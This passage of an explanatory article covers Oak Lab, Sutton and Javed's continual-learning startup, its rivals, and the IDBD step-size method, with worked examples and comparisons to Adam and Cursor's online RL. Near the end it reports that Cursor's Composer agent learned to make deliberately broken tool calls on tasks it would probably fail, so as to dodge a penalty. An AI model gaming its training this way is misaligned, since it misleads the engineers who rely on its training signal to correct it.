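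The launch reports don't cover how the founders incorporated the company, how much money it has or who invested. The only clue about investors comes from the founders' podcast interview with Sequoia Capital. While arguing that no program could simulate other people's minds, Sutton told his hosts, "I talked to you guys about investing today". Sequoia was one of Keen's first backers, so its interest wouldn't be surprising, but Sutton didn't mention a sum or a decision. The remark also affects how to read the interview, because the founders were explaining their ideas to people who might invest.

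The departure was a serious loss for Keen. Sutton and Javed were two of the six researchers on Carmack's 2025 slides, along with Carmack himself, Joseph Modayil, Gloria Kennickell and Lucas Nestler. If nobody else had joined or left since then, Keen lost a third of its research staff in one day. It kept some of its experience with the Atari robot if Modayil, who was second author on that paper, stayed.

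Sutton left Keen less than three years after joining. The launch reports don't cover Keen's plans without him or whether it is still working towards a prototype by 2030. Its work since July is also unclear.

### A small team that already agrees

Javed told Sequoia that Oak Lab was hiring, but that he and Sutton already had most of the first team in mind. They want people who have thought about these ideas for a long time. The company will start small and grow slowly to "maybe a handful or two or three", or roughly five to fifteen people. At its largest, DeepMind's Edmonton office had about twice as many staff as the top of that range.

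The reason he gave for growing slowly is that everyone they hire "has to come to see what we see", and not everyone does. Sutton added that they wanted to be "super aligned", by which he meant agreed among themselves. (In AI safety the word usually means that a system's goals match those of people.)

Neither founder described a test or an interview process. When Alfred Lin of Sequoia asked Sutton how he had picked his students over the decades, Sutton said he wasn't particularly good at it and was sometimes just lucky. He said David Silver had picked him. Similarly, Sutton and Javed began working together after somebody mentioned Javed's work in a meeting, and Javed applied for the doctorate only later. If Oak Lab hires mainly from people the founders have already worked with, it will choose in much the same way, with better information about each person than an interview provides.

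A team like this loses little time arguing about first principles, which helps when the plan is unusual and money may be short. However, its members are unlikely to question the plan itself. A company that hires only believers in the Alberta Plan will avoid the sameness that Carmack saw in the large laboratories, but its members may think just as much alike. They would depend on their experiments and on outside critics to find out if a basic assumption is wrong.

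### Why a new company, and what it is for

Javed argued that the large laboratories can't take his approach. He thinks the field is stuck in a local minimum, a term from the mathematics of training for a set of weights where every small change increases the error, even though a much better set exists further away. He said that a new kind of algorithm will almost certainly do worse than existing ones at first, and that the big companies are "so locked into a product" that they can't accept that.

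Javed is partly right, but "can't" is too strong. A company can leave its product alone and let a separate team work on something that performs badly for years, as DeepMind did in Edmonton for five and a half years. The closure of that office suggests a weaker version of his point, that companies can easily stop research that doesn't help their main product.

A startup avoids that problem, but its investors also have to watch things get worse before they get better, and they can decline to fund the next round. It helps if the early experiments are cheap, as they were with Keen's robot and the streaming agent on a microcontroller.

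Lin also asked what kind of company Oak Lab would be if everything went right. Sutton answered with a research goal, which was to implement the architecture, achieve genuine continual learning, and have the agent form abstractions so that it could plan and reason. He found it hard to imagine exactly what would happen after that. Earlier in the conversation he had given examples of where such an agent might be used, including a robot, a system that routes data through the internet, and a phone assistant that gradually learns what its owner wants. He didn't present any of them as a planned product. He set no firm deadline, but hoped to produce much better continual deep learning "in the next couple years".

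### Other companies with a similar complaint

Oak Lab joined a group of new companies whose founders think that larger language models won't be enough. Silver had left Google DeepMind a few months earlier to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. The table gives the first large sum that each company announced; some may have raised more since.

| Company | Founder | Sum announced | How its approach differs |
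|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led AlphaGo | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Reinforcement learning on a very large scale, with knowledge discovered from the agent's own experience |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | About $1 billion, March 2026 | World models that learn to predict video and other sensor data in abstract form |
| Adaption Labs | Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at Cohere, with Sudip Roy | $50 million, February 2026 | Models that adjust to a task cheaply while in use, without a full round of retraining |
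| NeoCognition | Yu Su of Ohio State University | $40 million, April 2026 | Agents that specialize by learning how one field of work operates |
| Oak Lab | Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed | No figure in the launch reports | Learning from a single stream of experience, without replay, in weights that never freeze |

The Next Web grouped Sutton, LeCun and Silver as people who think a machine should learn from experience, as a child does. The description is loosely true, but LeCun means something quite different by learning from experience. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning without labels or rewards as the cake itself and reinforcement learning as only the cherry on top. V-JEPA 2, a world model that his former colleagues at Meta released in 2025, was trained in the order he prefers. It first learned from more than a million hours of video, with no actions or rewards,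 and then needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to learn the effects of a robot arm's movements. Sutton's agent would act from the beginning and never stop refining its world model.

Silver is much closer to Sutton, his former supervisor and co-author. The main difference may be how much experience an agent gets and what that experience costs. Silver's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialized chips. An agent in the real world has one body and can't repeat its life 44 million times. Sutton and Javed are therefore trying to build an agent that learns more from each moment. A company with a billion dollars can also afford to generate far more moments, at least where a good simulator exists.

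Adaption Labs and NeoCognition start from the more practical complaint that a general model doesn't get better at a customer's particular job by doing it. Javed made the same complaint about Cursor's code-completion model. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without "100,000 other people" pulling it in other directions. The three companies may therefore compete for the same customers, even though Oak Lab wants to replace the underlying learning algorithm and the other two could sell something useful without doing so.

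These investments show that well-known researchers can now raise large sums for alternatives to ever larger language models. Silver's first round was 55 times the size of Keen's in 2022. The investments are much weaker evidence that the alternatives work, because investors committed the money before the companies had results. Reputation clearly matters a lot to investors. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, had raised $3 billion by January 2026, according to Fortune, and it has published almost nothing about its methods.

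The founders also did not all conclude independently that current AI is flawed. Silver learned much of his approach from Sutton. Sequoia backed Keen, co-led Silver's round and then talked to Sutton about investing. LeCun's agreement is more informative because he reached his doubts separately, but he agrees only that something is missing. If he is right that a machine can learn most of what it needs by watching, Oak Lab is working on a small part of the problem.

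## July 2026: the first research post and the learning of step sizes

Oak Lab's first research post is about how deep learning sets the step size, which is how far each weight moves after an error. This account relies on a report by The Next Web, which doesn't reproduce the figures. Sutton and Javed start by contrasting the data that today's models learn from, which people have collected, cleaned and filtered, with a robot's own raw experience, which is part pattern and part noise.

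Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on one example or a small batch at a time, can't separate the two, so the robot's error in the hall changed the weight on the poster as much as the weight on the floor. A meaningless change like that distorts later forecasts, and the new errors also change all the other weights. These accidental changes cancel out on average, but some are present at any given moment.

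Sutton and Javed's remedy is IDBD, an old algorithm of Sutton's, and NetworkIDBD, a new version for neural networks. In their tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern where noise overwhelmed SGD. The press report doesn't include the figures, so it is unclear how large the difference was or how carefully they had tuned SGD. However, IDBD is fully documented, and readers can use it to check most of the argument.

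### How IDBD works

*Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (Sutton, 1992) introduced Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, or IDBD, for a learner that adds up weighted inputs. Each weight has its own step size, and the algorithm learns the step sizes along with the weights. It is called "Delta-Bar-Delta" because it compares the latest correction to a weight (delta) with a running record of earlier ones (bar delta), and "incremental" because it does this after every example.

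Let xᵢ be an input, wᵢ its weight and δ the error, which is the correct answer minus the learner's answer. After each example, IDBD makes four calculations for every weight, in this order:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ

αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ [1 − αᵢ xᵢ²]⁺ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

The third line is ordinary gradient descent, except that each weight has its own step size, αᵢ. The learner stores the step size as its logarithm, βᵢ, which keeps αᵢ above zero. Adding a fixed amount to βᵢ multiplies αᵢ by a fixed factor, so the step size can shrink from 0.1 to 0.001 fairly quickly. The meta step size θ sets how fast the step sizes change, and hᵢ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. The small plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero.

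Sutton derived these rules by applying gradient descent twice, once to the weights and once to the step sizes. A step size has no direct effect on the learner's answer. It matters only because it has shaped the weight, so the derivation needs to know how different the weight would be now if βᵢ had been slightly higher all along. That quantity is hᵢ, or ∂wᵢ/∂βᵢ. The direction in which βᵢ should move to reduce the squared error is then

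−½ ∂δ²/∂βᵢ ≈ δ xᵢ hᵢ

which gives the first line. The approximation ignores the small effect of βᵢ on the other weights, which exists because all weights share one error.

The rule for hᵢ comes from differentiating the weight update in the third line:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ + αᵢ xᵢ ∂δ/∂βᵢ

A higher weight raises the answer and lowers the error, so ∂δ/∂βᵢ is about −xᵢhᵢ. Substituting gives hᵢ(1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢδxᵢ, the fourth line. Earlier movements fade from the record because later corrections would have offset part of any difference. Many rival methods keep only an average of past gradients. According to *Online ICA with Local Rate Adaptation*, such an average captures only the immediate effect of a step size, while Sutton's record captures its long-term effect.

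Suppose the last few corrections all raised a weight, so that hᵢ is positive. If the new correction also raises it, the product δxᵢhᵢ is positive and the step size grows, because larger steps would already have brought the weight closer to where it needs to be. If the new correction lowers the weight, the step size shrinks because the earlier steps went too far.

Sutton also described IDBD as an incremental form of hold-one-out cross-validation, in which a developer trains a learner on all the examples except one and tests it on the one left out. IDBD uses each new example first to test the results of the current step sizes and then as training data. In Sutton's 2025 abstract for NeurIPS, an OaK agent likewise learns its step sizes by "online cross-validation".

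### Four trips by hand

Suppose the robot forecasts how many minutes longer or shorter than usual its trip to the charger will be. One input is +1 when the corridor is busy and −1 when it is empty. The other is +1 when a poster is up and −1 when there isn't one. A busy corridor lengthens the trip by four minutes, an empty one shortens it by four, and the poster makes no difference. Both weights start at 0 and both step sizes start at 0.1. The meta step size is 0.1.

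On the first trip the corridor is busy and the poster is up. The robot forecasts 0 and is wrong by 4. There is no record of earlier movements, so the step sizes stay the same. Both weights rise by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and both values of h become 0.4.

On the second trip the corridor is busy again, but the poster is gone, so its input is −1. The two weights now cancel, which makes the forecast 0 and the error 4 again. For the corridor, β rises by 0.1 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which multiplies its step size by exp(0.16), or 1.17. For the poster, the negative input makes β fall by 0.16, which multiplies its step size by 0.85. The corridor's weight then rises by 0.117 × 4 = 0.47, while the poster's weight falls by 0.085 × 4 = 0.34, to close to zero. The table continues the calculation for two more trips.

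| Trip | Corridor | Poster | Error | Step size, corridor | Step size, poster | Weight, corridor | Weight, poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Busy | Up | 4.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Busy | Gone | 4.00 | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 3 | Empty | Up | −3.19 | 0.153 | 0.085 | 1.36 | −0.21 |
| 4 | Busy | Up | 2.85 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.97 | 0.01 |

After four trips, the corridor's step size has more than doubled and the poster's has fallen by a fifth. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the corridor's weight would have reached only 1.44. The poster's step size falls slowly because its corrections partly cancel out in h, which leaves little to compare the next correction with.

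The corridor's step size will shrink once its weight is near 4, because random variation in the trip times will then push the weight alternately up and down. A large step size therefore shows that a weight still has to move, not necessarily that the input is useful. In *Automatic Step-Size Adaptation in Incremental Supervised Learning*, a thesis that Sutton supervised, Mahmood (2010) interprets an input with a step size of zero as irrelevant. That would be a mistake for an input whose effect is large and never changes. An agent that discarded features with small step sizes would lose some of its most settled knowledge.

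A small step size also preserves the weight's current value, even if that value is wrong. If the poster's step size had dropped to almost zero after the third trip, its weight would have stayed at a meaningless −0.21. *Learning to Forget* (2026) combines IDBD with weight decay, which pulls such leftover values towards zero. But a fixed amount of decay also shrinks correct weights, which recover slowly if their step sizes are small.

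### Twenty inputs, five of them useful

The standard test for IDBD comes from the 1992 paper. The learner has 20 random inputs. The correct weights for 15 inputs are always zero, and the other five weights are +1 or −1. Every 20 examples, one of those five weights changes sign, so the learner can never stop adjusting. Sutton found that IDBD did better than gradient descent with a single step size on tasks of this type, and that it learned the best step sizes.

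Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, repeated the test over 200,000 examples. They added a learner programmed in advance to leave the right 15 weights at zero and use the best single step size for the rest. IDBD did as well without any of this information.

Their errors appear only as curves, but the set-up is simple enough to calculate how much there was to gain. With random inputs of this kind, one update multiplies the expected squared error by

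1 − 2α + (n + 2) α²

where n is the number of weights that move. The term 2α is what the correction removes. The last term is the damage from moving so many weights on the evidence of one example, and it grows with every extra input. When all 20 weights move, the best update removes 1/22 of the squared error, or 4.5 percent. When only the five useful ones move, it removes 1/7, or 14 percent. For a single moving weight the best step size comes out at 1/3, which agrees with the 0.33 that Degris and colleagues measured in a version with two inputs.

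With the flips taken into account, the average squared error settles at about 3.4 for the best single step size and about 1.4 for the informed learner. A learner that always answered zero would have an error of 5, so SGD with one step size achieves less than half of the possible improvement. It does worse with more useless inputs. With 1,000 of them, the best update removes only a tenth of a percent of the error, and the flips come much faster than the learner can follow. The informed learner's error would still be 1.4. This gap is the strongest argument for Oak Lab's approach, because a camera delivers far more irrelevant signals than relevant ones.

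IDBD takes time to reach the lower error because it starts with the same step size for every weight and must learn from the examples which step sizes to reduce. Until then, noise affects it as much as it affects SGD.

### How Adam and RMSProp differ

Adam also gives every weight its own step size. So does its predecessor RMSProp, which uses

αᵢ = η / √(gᵢ + ε)

Here gᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient for that weight, η is a step size the developer chooses for the whole network, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Weights with large gradients get small step sizes. Adam does the same and also replaces each gradient with an average of recent ones. Degris and colleagues call this normalization, because it evens out the scale of the updates without checking whether the new step sizes reduce the error.

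On each of the robot's four trips, the corridor and the poster had the same squared gradient (16, 16, about 10.2 and about 8.1), because both inputs are always +1 or −1 and share the same error. RMSProp would therefore always have given them the same step size. The inputs differ in the signs of their successive corrections, but squaring removes those signs.

The results match this explanation. On the problem with 20 inputs, Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than plain SGD. On the version with two inputs, where one correct weight is always zero and the other flips, RMSProp changed both step sizes by nearly equal amounts. In two of the three runs shown, it finished further from the best combination of step sizes than it had started. IDBD moved towards it each time.

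Degris and colleagues then tried a problem where RMSProp's adjustments go in the wrong direction. The learner has to follow a single number that drifts at random, and it sees the number only through noise. If the drift per step has a typical size σ and the noise a typical size of 1, the best step size is

α* = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) / 2

This gives a best step size of about 0.10 for slow drift (σ = 0.1) and about 0.91 for fast drift (σ = 3). Fast drift makes the errors larger, so the learner should take larger steps, but RMSProp divides by the size of the errors and takes smaller steps. In a run of a million steps, in which the rate of drift changed every 50,000 steps, IDBD followed the best step size closely.

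These tests are fair demonstrations, but they are small, and Sutton designed the main one to show what IDBD is for. Sutton and Javed were also two of the five researchers on the 2024 paper. The claim that Adam can't tell signal from noise is too strong as a general statement. In a doctoral thesis at Tübingen, Balles identified a mechanism in Adam that damps the weights whose gradients are mostly noise. If a weight's gradients average μ and scatter around that by σ, the damping factor is roughly

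|μ| / √(μ² + σ²)

With equal signal and noise the factor is 0.71, and with ten times as much noise as signal it is 0.10. Adam therefore shrinks the steps of a weight like the poster's to some extent. But at its usual setting, Adam estimates the signal by averaging only about the last ten gradients, and ten noisy gradients often seem to share a direction by chance. IDBD instead adds up evidence in βᵢ for as long as it runs.

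### The problem of the meta step size

IDBD takes little more computation than SGD. It needs a few extra multiplications per weight and, like Adam, stores two extra numbers for each. Even that matters in a system with a trillion weights running on 20 watts, but choosing θ is the more serious difficulty.

Suppose the robot measures its trips in seconds instead of minutes. The task is the same, but the error on the second trip is now 240 instead of 4, and h is 24 instead of 0.4. With θ = 0.1, β for the corridor would rise by 0.1 × 240 × 24 = 576 instead of 0.16. The new step size would have about 250 digits, and a single update would ruin the network.

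Degris and colleagues measured this sensitivity by changing the size of the flipping weights from 0.1 to 1 to 10. The best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for SGD didn't change. Most of the effect follows from the formula, because both δ and h grow in proportion to the target, so a hundredfold larger target makes their product 10,000 times larger. With IDBD, the developer doesn't have to choose each weight's step size, whether there are 20 or a million, but θ can be harder to set than SGD's step size.

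Mahmood, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper on streaming, had proposed a remedy called Autostep in his thesis. The algorithm divides each proposed change in β by a measure of how large such changes have recently been, so the units cancel out. It also limits the step sizes so that an update can't overshoot the answer. A single setting worked on three artificial problems and six prediction tasks with sensor data from a robot, and then on six new robot tasks. All of these learners were linear, however, and Degris and colleagues still called practical step-size optimization for deep networks an open question 14 years later.

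A version of Autostep has been used as a model of human learning. In *Modelling human exploration with light-weight meta reinforcement learning algorithms*, Ferguson, Fyshe and White (2025) had 204 people choose repeatedly among four coloured squares that paid out points. Of the three algorithms tested, this IDBD variant best fitted the choices of 88 percent of participants when the payouts stayed constant, 59 percent when they drifted gradually and 64 percent when they changed suddenly.

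That is weaker support for IDBD than it sounds, because each task lasted only 300 choices, too few for the rate at which the step sizes adapt to have an appreciable effect. Ferguson and colleagues also fitted the IDBD variant's initial expected payout to each person but always started the two alternatives at 100 points, which may explain some of the variant's advantage.

### Step sizes for reinforcement learning

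IDBD requires the correct answer after every example, but temporal-difference learning has only the robot's own next forecast to use as a target. *TIDBD* (2018) adapts IDBD to this setting and keeps a separate step size for each feature. Large steps are more dangerous here because an update can raise the target along with the forecast, and the two may then keep rising without limit. *Adaptive Step-Size for Online Temporal Difference Learning* derives an upper bound on the step size that prevents this when the forecasts are weighted sums of features.

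In 2024, Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton combined these lines of work in SwiftTD. It uses a modern form of temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces and learns a step size for each feature, as IDBD does. Two safeguards keep the learning stable. The first limits how much of an error one update can remove. If three features are all 1 and each has a step size of 0.2, an update would remove 60 percent of the error. With a limit of 10 percent, SwiftTD scales the three steps down to about 0.033 each for that update. The second then reduces the step sizes themselves, so the same excess doesn't recur on the next update.

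They tested SwiftTD on forecasts of future reward in Atari games. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier temporal-difference methods, even though it only added up weighted features, and it worked well over a wide range of settings. It deals with two of IDBD's main weaknesses, instability and the need for careful tuning. It also improved the results when they used it in the last layer of neural networks. The last layer is a linear learner whose features come from the layers before it, so this experiment did not show how to learn step sizes for the hidden layers.

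### What NetworkIDBD has to solve

NetworkIDBD is meant for those hidden layers. According to The Next Web, it learns to assign credit selectively, so that only signals with predictive value gain influence. The article doesn't explain how the algorithm does this or give the size of the networks.

IDBD can't simply be applied to every weight in a network. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies the corridor input x by a weight a, and the output multiplies the unit's signal by a second weight b. The gradient for a is then δ × b × x. If b is zero, as it is for a unit that continual backprop has just replaced, a receives no corrections and IDBD can't adjust its step size. If b later changes from 0.5 to −0.5, all the corrections to a reverse direction, although the corridor input is as informative as before. The original IDBD would treat the reversal as overshooting and shrink the step size for a, even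 though the change in b caused it.

A complete calculation would record how every step size has affected every weight, which takes a trillion numbers for a network with a million weights. IDBD records only how each step size has affected its own weight. This works well when inputs are independent and the learner only adds them up. In a network, units depend on each other by design, so the effects IDBD ignores can be large.

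The fading factor also causes trouble in deep networks. In a linear learner, 1 − αᵢxᵢ² shrinks the record because a correction always cancels part of an earlier difference in the weight. In a deep network, the error can curve downward instead of upward, so that a small difference in a weight grows with further training. The record can then grow too, which makes the changes to the step size larger.

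Nicol Schraudolph had already extended IDBD to networks with several layers in 1999, in an algorithm called Stochastic Meta-Descent. *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019) reports that his method tends to favour step sizes that are too small, and that it works only when the weights are updated by plain stochastic gradient descent. The same paper proposes AdaGain, which adjusts step sizes to keep the learner stable instead of directly reducing its error. None of these methods has displaced Adam. NetworkIDBD still needs to be shown to work reliably on large networks and difficult tasks, and the published descriptions of Oak Lab's first experiment don't claim that it does.

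### Where this stands in optimizer research

Sutton criticized gradient descent even before IDBD, in his 1986 paper *Two Problems with Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures for Networks*. He pointed out that it works poorly in ravines, where the error rises steeply in one direction and gently in another. In a simple example from Mahmood, one input varies three times as widely as the other, so the error is nine times as steep along that input's weight, and the learner zigzags down the slope.

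A step size for each weight solves this as long as the ravine runs along one of the weights. If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the ravine runs diagonally, and the learner has to adjust the two weights jointly. In general this takes a matrix of step sizes, which IDBD and Adam lack. For a million inputs, the matrix would have a trillion entries.

Much of the recent work on optimizers addresses this problem. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main components of current training methods. Shampoo and SOAP rescale updates with compact matrices for each layer, which handles some diagonal ravines while keeping the computation manageable. Muon adjusts the update to a whole layer so that no single direction dominates. Developers also use schedules that raise or lower the step size during training, and rules for scaling it with the size of the model.

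Most of these recipes are for networks that train once on large batches, for which the noise described in Oak Lab's post is a much smaller problem. Averaging the gradients of 1,024 examples reduces their random scatter by a factor of 32, and lowering the step size towards zero at the end of training removes most of what is left. A streaming agent can't use either method. Sutton's criticism of SGD is therefore strongest for the kind of agent he wants to build and applies less to the training of current language models.

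Degris and colleagues recommended combining normalization, which keeps updates stable, with step-size optimization, which adjusts step sizes to reduce error. They thought the combination might also help ordinary training by making hand-tuned schedules unnecessary.

Bai and colleagues replaced fixed schedules with an AI agent that watches a network train and rewrites the optimizer's code during the run. On image and language tasks for which nobody had tuned a recipe, the agent matched or beat the best off-the-shelf one. It came up with complicated schedules on its own, as well as ways to prevent sudden jumps in the error. Like Sutton, they think an optimizer should respond to what happens during learning. But their agent can change the update rule itself, while IDBD changes only the numbers in a rule that Sutton worked out by hand. A robot on 20 watts couldn't carry the capable AI model that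 their approach needs to supervise training, but a large laboratory could use such agents to search for better rules, including rules for streaming learners.

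## The Sequoia interview: why today's models stop learning

Sutton and Javed presented learned step sizes as half of a cure for catastrophic forgetting when Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin interviewed them for Sequoia Capital's podcast. The episode probably came out on 18 August 2026, five weeks after the founders announced Oak Lab. An article in The Next Web, online by Wednesday 19 August, says it was released on a Tuesday. Sequoia was an early backer of Keen and a possible investor in Oak Lab, so the founders had a reason to make their cure sound nearly ready.

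### What context can and can't change

Sutton dislikes the term "continual learning". Before the AI boom, he said, nobody would have needed the adjective, because people and animals never stop learning while they act. He finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system that no longer learns.

According to Javed, new context changes a frozen model's state (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and the model learned during training how to respond to different states. The note about the moved charger therefore helps only because the robot can already read and drive to the kitchen. If the sensors on its wheels failed, the robot would have to judge its speed from the camera alone. Somebody could describe the problem in a note, but the robot still couldn't steer by camera if it had never learned to.

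Javed's own example was people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, he said, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by looking at their feet. The best-known case is Ian Waterman, who lost touch and proprioception below the neck at 19, after an illness in 1971. He learned to walk again, but he has to watch his body and concentrate on every movement, and he falls if the lights go out. Another well-studied patient, whom researchers call GL, uses a wheelchair. So the brain's adaptation is slower and less complete than Javed made it sound. Still, Waterman built a new skill over many months without forgetting how to read or speak, and Oak Lab wants a machine that can also learn new skills without losing old ones.

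How much of a model's learning has to happen in its weights probably depends on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) turned common language-model tests into sequences of tasks and compared methods that revise a model's prompt, compress its context or train its weights. Online reinforcement learning adapted best when facts had changed, though noisy rewards disrupted it. The paper concludes that some changes require new weights, while tools around the model can handle others.

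Huang asked whether changing a small number of weights would be enough. Sutton pointed to all the new concepts a network forms during training and said this shouldn't happen only once. He was therefore asking for more than a model that remembers new facts.

### Cursor's models and Javed's own copy

The hosts had a counterexample in Cursor, whose code editor includes a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Users accept or reject each suggestion, and the company turns their choices into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and staying silent 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

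0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of being accepted has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has −0.15, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25 percent. Cursor needs an hour and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all the improvement came from making fewer suggestions that users would have rejected.

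Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its programming agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report producing a new version as often as every five hours. Each update uses billions of tokens from users' sessions and can change all the weights. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

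Javed accepted both models as examples of continual learning, but he wants a copy that he alone can teach. Cursor's experience shows why this is hard. Jackson and colleagues call their training signal noisy and say it takes large batches to make progress. If 100,000 equally active users supply enough data for one update in five hours, a single user would need 57 years. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations, which would be a compromise. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin explained that the startup Engram wants to go further by giving each team a model that keeps training on the team's knowledge. Oak Lab also wants personal weights, but it wants to learn them from one unrepeated stream.

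A personal model would also have no staff like Cursor's to check what it learns. Composer once learned to make broken tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company discarded those examples and so the agent avoided a penalty. Engineers discovered this and changed the training. They also test every version before release. Sutton said in the interview that people keep a language model's knowledge correct by working on it after the main training and then freezing it. His greatest ambition is a mind that keeps its own knowledge coherent while it goes on changing, but no method he named in the interview does this yet.

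### How the cure is supposed to work

Sutton called forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. Every weight would have its own learned step size, and most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the weights it should. New units would come from generate and test, as in continual backprop.

The two-weight robot shows why he wants both. Its weights of −6 on the grey floor and 0 on the poster give the correct value at home, but the second building has the same floor, no poster and a correct value of −20. Suppose the second building also has a blue door, and the robot creates a feature for it with a weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2. The floor's step size has fallen to 0.001 over long experience, because its weight seldom needs to change. The two weights share the correction of −14 in proportion to their step sizes, so the door's weight ends at about −13.93 and the floor's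 at about −6.07, which add up to the correct −20. When the robot returns home, where there is no blue door, it values the hall at about −6.07, still close to the correct −6.

Without the blue-door feature, learning step sizes makes the forgetting worse. The floor is then the only active input, and every correction moves its weight in the same direction. Under IDBD's update rule, this means the steps are too small, so the step size increases. With an initial step size of 0.1 and a meta step size of 0.01, the floor's step size grows to 0.34 in five trips and its weight falls to −15.3. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the weight would have fallen only to −11.7. IDBD is designed to reduce the errors the robot makes now, and a building the robot has left produces no errors. A tiny step size therefore protects old knowledge only until new experience repeatedly contradicts it.

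Javed concedes that he doesn't think developers could start updating an existing language model with these algorithms. He thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch, because the algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. The robot example helps explain why. The robot needed long experience to find out that the floor's weight should hardly change, and a finished language model doesn't come with such a record for each of its weights. Someone might still be able to add one later, for instance by starting every step size near zero and letting further training raise the ones that need to grow.

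Starting again would be expensive, but Sutton expects developers to do it rarely. He said that once a robot has learned a great deal, they will copy it and let the copies continue from there.

Javed acknowledged that many researchers explored learning to learn between 2016 and 2018. They trained a network on a chosen set of problems, as he and White did in 2019, whereas Oak Lab wants the network to pick up the skill from a single stream of experience.

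The published tests of the two ingredients don't show that the cure works. Continual backprop doesn't yet address forgetting, as Dohare and colleagues acknowledged, and the experiments with IDBD and SwiftTD didn't test whether a learner kept what it no longer practised. The nearest evidence from Alberta may come from a method that Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood published in 2024. It makes smaller changes to useful weights and larger, partly random changes to the rest. In fairly small image networks, it reduced both forgetting and loss of plasticity. That makes a cure plausible, but calling the problem "totally curable" is a forecast.

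### How much language models forget

Researchers disagree about how severe forgetting is in large models. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, describes it as a slow erosion of particular abilities, which is harder to detect than the sudden collapse common in small networks. *CLaaS* (2026), which presents a system for updating models from feedback received during use, cites evidence from models of one to seven billion parameters that forgetting gets worse as models grow. Both can be right, because a larger model has more abilities to lose, and a developer who tests only a few of them may miss the damage.

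Two experiments measured the damage. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts. They filled each batch with 64 paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions it had been able to answer before.

They compared three ways of updating it. Full finetuning can change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Their own method replaces one layer of the network with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a tiny fraction. For each fact, it changes just the 500 slots most specific to that fact, by this score:

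score = (slot's share of all memory use in the current batch) × ln[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and b is how many of them use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 1 percent of the memory use for a new fact but is used in 900 of the reference batches. Its score is 0.01 × ln(1,001/901) = 0.001. Another accounts for 0.5 percent but is used in four reference batches, so it scores 0.005 × ln(1,001/5) = 0.026. The method changes only the second slot, since the first probably does general work such as grammar. When Lin and colleagues changed every slot that a fact used, the model still forgot catastrophically.

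In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. One such fact was that a certain metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. They used LoRA to write twenty facts into the weights one at a time, then asked about the first nineteen. The questions went beyond recall, for example by requiring the model to work out that a vessel made of this metal would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

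| Experiment | Way of training | Old knowledge left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 1,000 facts | Full finetuning | 11% of the original NaturalQuestions score |
| | LoRA | 29% |
| | Sparse memory | 89% |
| O'Neill and colleagues, 20 facts | Same statement repeated | 1% of questions about earlier facts correct |
| | Imitating a copy that has the fact in its prompt | 13% to 31%, depending on the version |
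| | 24 varied examples per fact | 46% |

The sparse memory method comes close to Sutton's description of a network in which only the right places change. In effect, it gives 500 slots a large step size and everything else a step size of zero, and it chooses new slots for each batch. But it chooses them using a record of which slots ordinary text uses, which helps it protect those slots, while IDBD has only the current stream. Lin and colleagues also found that their method caused less forgetting with plain SGD than with a version of Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. This suggests that individual step sizes don't help automatically, because they have to reflect what the model should keep.

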